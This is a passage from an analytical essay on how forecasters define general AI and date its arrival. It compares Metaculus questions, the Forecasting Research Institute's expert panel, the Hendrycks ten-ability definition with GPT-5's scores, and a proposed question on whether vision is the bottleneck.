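Besiroglu proposed a much harder test, in which a model downloads an arbitrary game from the online store Steam and plays it to the end. The game should have come out after the model's training and have no tutorials or earlier versions online. He chose this test because it would combine long context, multimodal ability, reasoning and agency. No model appears to have passed it, and the closest result is still GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a *Slay the Spire 2* challenge.

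On the Epoch podcast, Erdil said that a sudden improvement at existing Pokémon games would affect his views, and that competence at unfamiliar ones would be more impressive. The vision-only runs of Pokémon FireRed meet the first condition, but no model has clearly met the second.

Revenue has grown faster than Erdil once expected. In November 2023 he thought the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. The figure in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) would put OpenAI alone well into that range after less than three years. The figure is uncertain. It comes from unnamed sources and projects a full year's revenue from recent sales.

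Besiroglu gave OpenAI about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue and said that this would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would. If revenue started at $70 billion and tripled each year, it would reach $210 billion after one year and $630 billion after two. By his standard, revenue has not yet given him a reason to change his forecast substantially, but it could fairly soon. Even $500 billion would be indirect evidence, since customers could pay that much for coding and written work even if models still had poor vision.

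Erdil had shortened his own timeline for AI that could do any remote job before any of these results. He estimated 40 years in November 2023 (roughly 2063), about 30 in the Epoch podcast (roughly 2055) and about 20 in April 2025 (roughly 2045). In the podcast he said he had been too pessimistic mainly because he underestimated progress in mathematics and revenue growth, neither of which depends much on vision.

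He, Besiroglu and Barnett do not appear to have published new dates since then. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares successive forecasts by prominent researchers and names Besiroglu as an exception to the general shortening of timelines between 2023 and 2025. Among the forecasters it tracks, most of those who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, and all of those who revised them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

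The AI Futures Project's dates followed a similar course. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) gave a substantial chance of superhuman coders by 2027. The group's December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before then. In the first quarter of 2026, the group reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

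Much of the evidence behind the 2026 revisions concerns software. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of software time horizons that looked clearly too conservative by early March. Anyone who thinks automated research will solve everything else should shorten their timeline a good deal, but those who count abilities as Besiroglu does have less reason to, because coding was already on his list of abilities gained.

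## How forecasting questions define general AI

Forecasters can agree about the technology and still give different dates for general AI because they define it differently. Ege Erdil's date of about 2045 is for AI that can do any remote job, so clumsy robots would not delay it. A well-known forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, is for a system that must be able to assemble a model car, so its date also depends on progress in robotics.

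Public arguments have the same problem. In September 2026, Nvidia head Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived." According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped write one of the definitions below, but Forrester criticizes him for then relying on ten requirements from a bet, some of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

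Requirements for sight, hearing or movement explain only some of the disagreement over dates. The latest date below is for a definition that excludes physical work.

### "Weakly general" AI on Metaculus

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, wrote the older of the site's two main questions. It now asks about the first "weakly general AI system", but an earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the name AGI for the same kind of system. A single system has to do four things:

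- pass for a person in a typed conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, a Turing test competition
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, "using just images of the exam pages"
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from "just visual inputs and standard controls", and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

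The conversation and the pronoun puzzles need only text, while the exam and the game also need vision. A text-only model that relies on a separate program to describe the exam pages might not count, because the rules exclude systems "cobbled together" from specialized parts.

The question was still open in late October 2026, and people disagree about which condition is keeping it from resolving. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the conversation the hardest condition, because it is the only test in which someone tries to make the system fail. According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, a rather loose summary, Ethan Mollick thinks only the Atari game is left.

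Even if he is right, poor vision may not be the reason, since models have finished *Pokémon FireRed* from the screen alone. *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires well-timed jumps, and the 100-hour limit tests how fast the system learns.

The exam condition could rule out a model for reasons unrelated to its ability, because it requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Training data drawn from much of the web probably contains more than that, though outsiders can't easily check.

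### The "first general AI system" on Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder test. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the wording from March 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, includes the programming condition in full. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, in which participants can "send text, images, and audio files"
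- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and others
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer

The exam questions and the programming problems are in text, and current models have probably met those conditions or come close. The conversation requires vision and hearing, and the model car requires vision and movement. This question was also still open in late October 2026. The car is probably the largest remaining obstacle, given how much trouble robots have with unfamiliar tasks.

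However, the rules are more lenient than they look. A single successful assembly is enough, so the robot doesn't have to be reliable. The question can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets all the conditions.

The table gives the community's median dates on three occasions.

| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Difference |
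|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 months |

Both Metaculus dates moved earlier between June and October. In February 2025, when Metaculus counted 1,499 forecasters, the date for the first general system was April 2030. It then shifted later by more than three years and has now moved most of the way back. About 1,900 people have now made forecasts, so some of the movement may reflect a change in who was forecasting.

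The forecast for the weak question has a longer history of changes. The Decoder once reported a median forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the one in early 2020. That month has passed, and the question remains open.

The middle half of the latest forecast for the weak question runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so its lower end had already passed. A past date is possible because the question resolves to the date when a developer publicly describes the system, even if judges accept it later. Forecasters therefore saw about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already been announced, unless some had not updated old forecasts.

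### Why the difference is not the price of multimodality

Both questions require vision, but they differ in more than hearing and robotics, so the 38 months between their dates can't be read as the extra time those two abilities need. The later question also has tougher judges, a broad exam and a programming test. Only the "weak" question requires learning a video game, so a system could in principle pass the "general" test and fail the "weak" one.

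The gap between two median dates also isn't the same as the expected wait between two events. In October 2025, 41 forecasters directly estimated the time from a system passing the silver Turing test to the arrival of AGI. Their median was 1.33 years (about 16 months), compared with 68 months in the table, but their question had a different starting point and the group was much smaller.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) allows a slightly closer comparison, since it leaves out the robot and the written tests. In October 2022, its forecast was May 2029, four years earlier than the forecast for the first general system. This suggests that forecasters expected the robot to take extra time, but only 175 people had answered, and the two Turing tests may not be equally hard.

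Under these definitions, superintelligence may arrive before a robot that can assemble a model car, even though most people would consider superintelligence far more advanced. Metaculus forecasters expect weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28.1 months after that. This puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first general system, which requires such a robot. The estimate is rough because only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, and medians from different groups don't strictly add.

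80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the question is too strict for someone interested in remote work or research, because robotics is behind, but also too lenient, because it does not test for long projects or new scientific ideas.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events (*Introducing LEAP*). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in "every primarily non-physical occupation". Running the system can't cost more than five times as much as human labour.

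Leaving out physical work is common. METR uses "AGI" for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. Google DeepMind's definition covers "a wide range of non-physical tasks", as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*

The FRI definition implicitly requires vision and hearing because it covers every job. Radiologists interpret scans, interpreters follow speech, and film editors work with both images and sound. Text is enough for much of the work of lawyers, programmers and analysts, but a text-only system fails the definition if even one job needs vision for more than 10% of its tasks.

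Both the breadth and the cost limit still look unmet. The best system in the OSWorld 2.0 tests finished about one long computer task in five, at a cost of about $220 for each hour of human work it replaced. That cost is within the limit only for people whose labour costs at least $44 an hour:

$220 / 5 = $44

The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a median date of 2047.

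These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are not directly comparable with those on Metaculus. Combining the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

On the same basis, the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The panel's date is more than 25 years later than the date for a Metaculus question that requires a robot. Matching a professional's skill in every occupation is much harder than completing four demonstrations, and the two groups of forecasters also differ.

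Who answers a forecasting question may affect the forecast at least as much as how the question defines AGI. 80,000 Hours cites a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters used the Metaculus definition and gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Metaculus users now give about a 75% chance by October 2036. The two forecasts use nearly the same definition, so it can't explain much of the difference. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, and Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

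When a question asks what a panel will agree on, the answers also depend on how quickly forecasters expect the panel to recognize AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 might expect the panel to accept it only in 2050. FRI has already had to revise how it presents another question that asked people to predict the panel's later opinion.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It divides cognition into ten broad abilities, using a theory that psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

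| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Sight and hearing have 20 points in their own rows, and another 8 of the 10 points for working memory require a model to remember pictures, sounds or combinations of them. A perfect text-only model could so score at most 72, and probably less, because some of the other tests of memory and speed also use images or sound. The definition leaves out touch and movement, apart from a small test with a mouse pointer.

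GPT-5 earned 12 of those 28 points and missed the other 16. It missed another 27 elsewhere, including 10 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Perfect vision and hearing would have raised its score to 73, while perfecting everything else instead would have raised it to 84. On this definition, vision and hearing accounted for a large part, but less than half, of what GPT-5 lacked.

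GPT-5's scores on individual skills were also uneven. It got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgment. In vision, it got half the points for perception, two-thirds for generating images, and none for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes.

These scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026. People assign them by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have published an update, since the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. There seems to be no regular forecast of when a model will score 100, but in October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues considered that unlikely within a year.

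*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) agrees that the systems evaluated in 2025 fail this definition, which requires matching people across the whole set of abilities. It also points out that the definition is ambiguous about whether a system counts if it can do these things only when prompted.

### An average score or every ability

At a pass mark of 100%, it doesn't matter whether a definition uses the average or requires every ability, because the average can't reach 100% unless all ten abilities do. At any lower mark, the choice matters. Suppose the mark is 90%, and a model scores 97% on nine abilities and 40% on vision:

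(9 × 97 + 40) / 10 = 91.3%

The model passes on average but fails if every ability has to reach 90%.

| Version of the model | Nine other abilities | Vision | Average | Result by average | Result if every ability must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 40% | 91.3% | Pass | Fail |
| Better at everything except vision | 100% | 40% | 94.0% | Pass | Fail |
| Better at vision | 97% | 90% | 96.3% | Pass | Pass |

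If developers built the original model in 2029 and brought its vision up to 90% in 2034, two forecasters could predict both events correctly and still give dates for AGI five years apart, because they applied different rules. Under the stricter rule, AGI arrives when the last required ability passes. In this example that ability is vision, so better text reasoning can't bring the date forward unless it also improves vision.

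Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system could get a total score of 90% on their own measure with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the separate scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the two rules. For scores s₁ to s₁₀ and any p other than zero:

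score = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities count for more, and the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. At p = 0, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product. GPT-5 scores 58% with the ordinary average (one point above the total in the table), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% at p = −1. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives Fourati's preferred score of 24%.

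The 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A number 100 times smaller would reduce the score from 16% to about 10%. The 24% also depends on this arbitrary choice of number.

The calculation is still useful for comparing obstacles. If all ten abilities are necessary, GPT-5's most urgent problem was memory rather than vision. Raising memory storage from 0% to 30% would lift the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%, while raising vision by the same amount, from 40% to 70%, would lift it only to about 17%.

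The other definitions also mix the two rules. FRI requires success in every occupation but allows failure on 10% of the tasks within each. The older Metaculus wording, which Manifold preserves, required at least 75% in every exam subject and a 90% average. The March 2026 wording keeps only the average, so a system can now score zero in one of the 57 subjects and still meet the requirement if it averages about 91.6% in the rest.

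### A question about the limit itself

No forecaster or survey appears to have asked directly whether text reasoning or multimodality limits general AI. The FRI panel came fairly close by asking what share of its experts will agree, by the end of 2030, that each of several weaknesses is a serious cognitive limitation. But a panelist could agree about several weaknesses without saying which one holds back the others. Metaculus lets users vote on factors that might change a forecast. In March 2026, 84 votes on its forecast for the first general AI system were for a war between China and Taiwan, and 10 were for a factor about reliable agents.

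In a good example of a precise question about vision, Ren asks whether, by the end of 2026, an AI will reliably tell from video whether a chess player has broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move any piece they touch. Critics must first have ample opportunity to find games that fool the system. But a failure would not show whether the AI had missed the touch or misapplied the rule.

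A question aimed at the dispute itself could be:

*On 1 July 2028, will accurate written descriptions allow the leading AI model to solve at least half of the visual problems it cannot solve from the images?*

It could resolve under these rules:

- The model is the highest-ranked one on Artificial Analysis' general index that accepts images and video.
- The test has 800 new, unpublished problems, divided equally among diagrams, photographs, short videos and computer screens.
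- People who have not seen the questions write the descriptions. Organizers keep only problems that other people can solve from the description alone.
- The model also gets a second attempt at each failed problem from the original images. Organizers subtract the share it solves this way, since some failures are bad luck.
- If the model fails fewer than 100 problems, the organizers cancel the question, because vision is no longer much of an obstacle on this test.

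Suppose the model fails 200 problems. It then solves 110 from descriptions and 20 on a second look at the images:

(110 − 20) / 200 = 45%

The answer would be a narrow no, given a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A clear yes would support the view that intake is a separate bottleneck, while a clear no would mean that the model fails mostly for other reasons, such as weak reasoning or missing knowledge.

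The test would somewhat understate the importance of vision because it leaves out scenes that people can't describe adequately in words. It also wouldn't show whether training on video improves reasoning or whether general AI needs a body. But forecasters could reasonably disagree about the answer, since the comparable minimum share in the geometry tests was below half for o3 and above half for Claude Sonnet 4.
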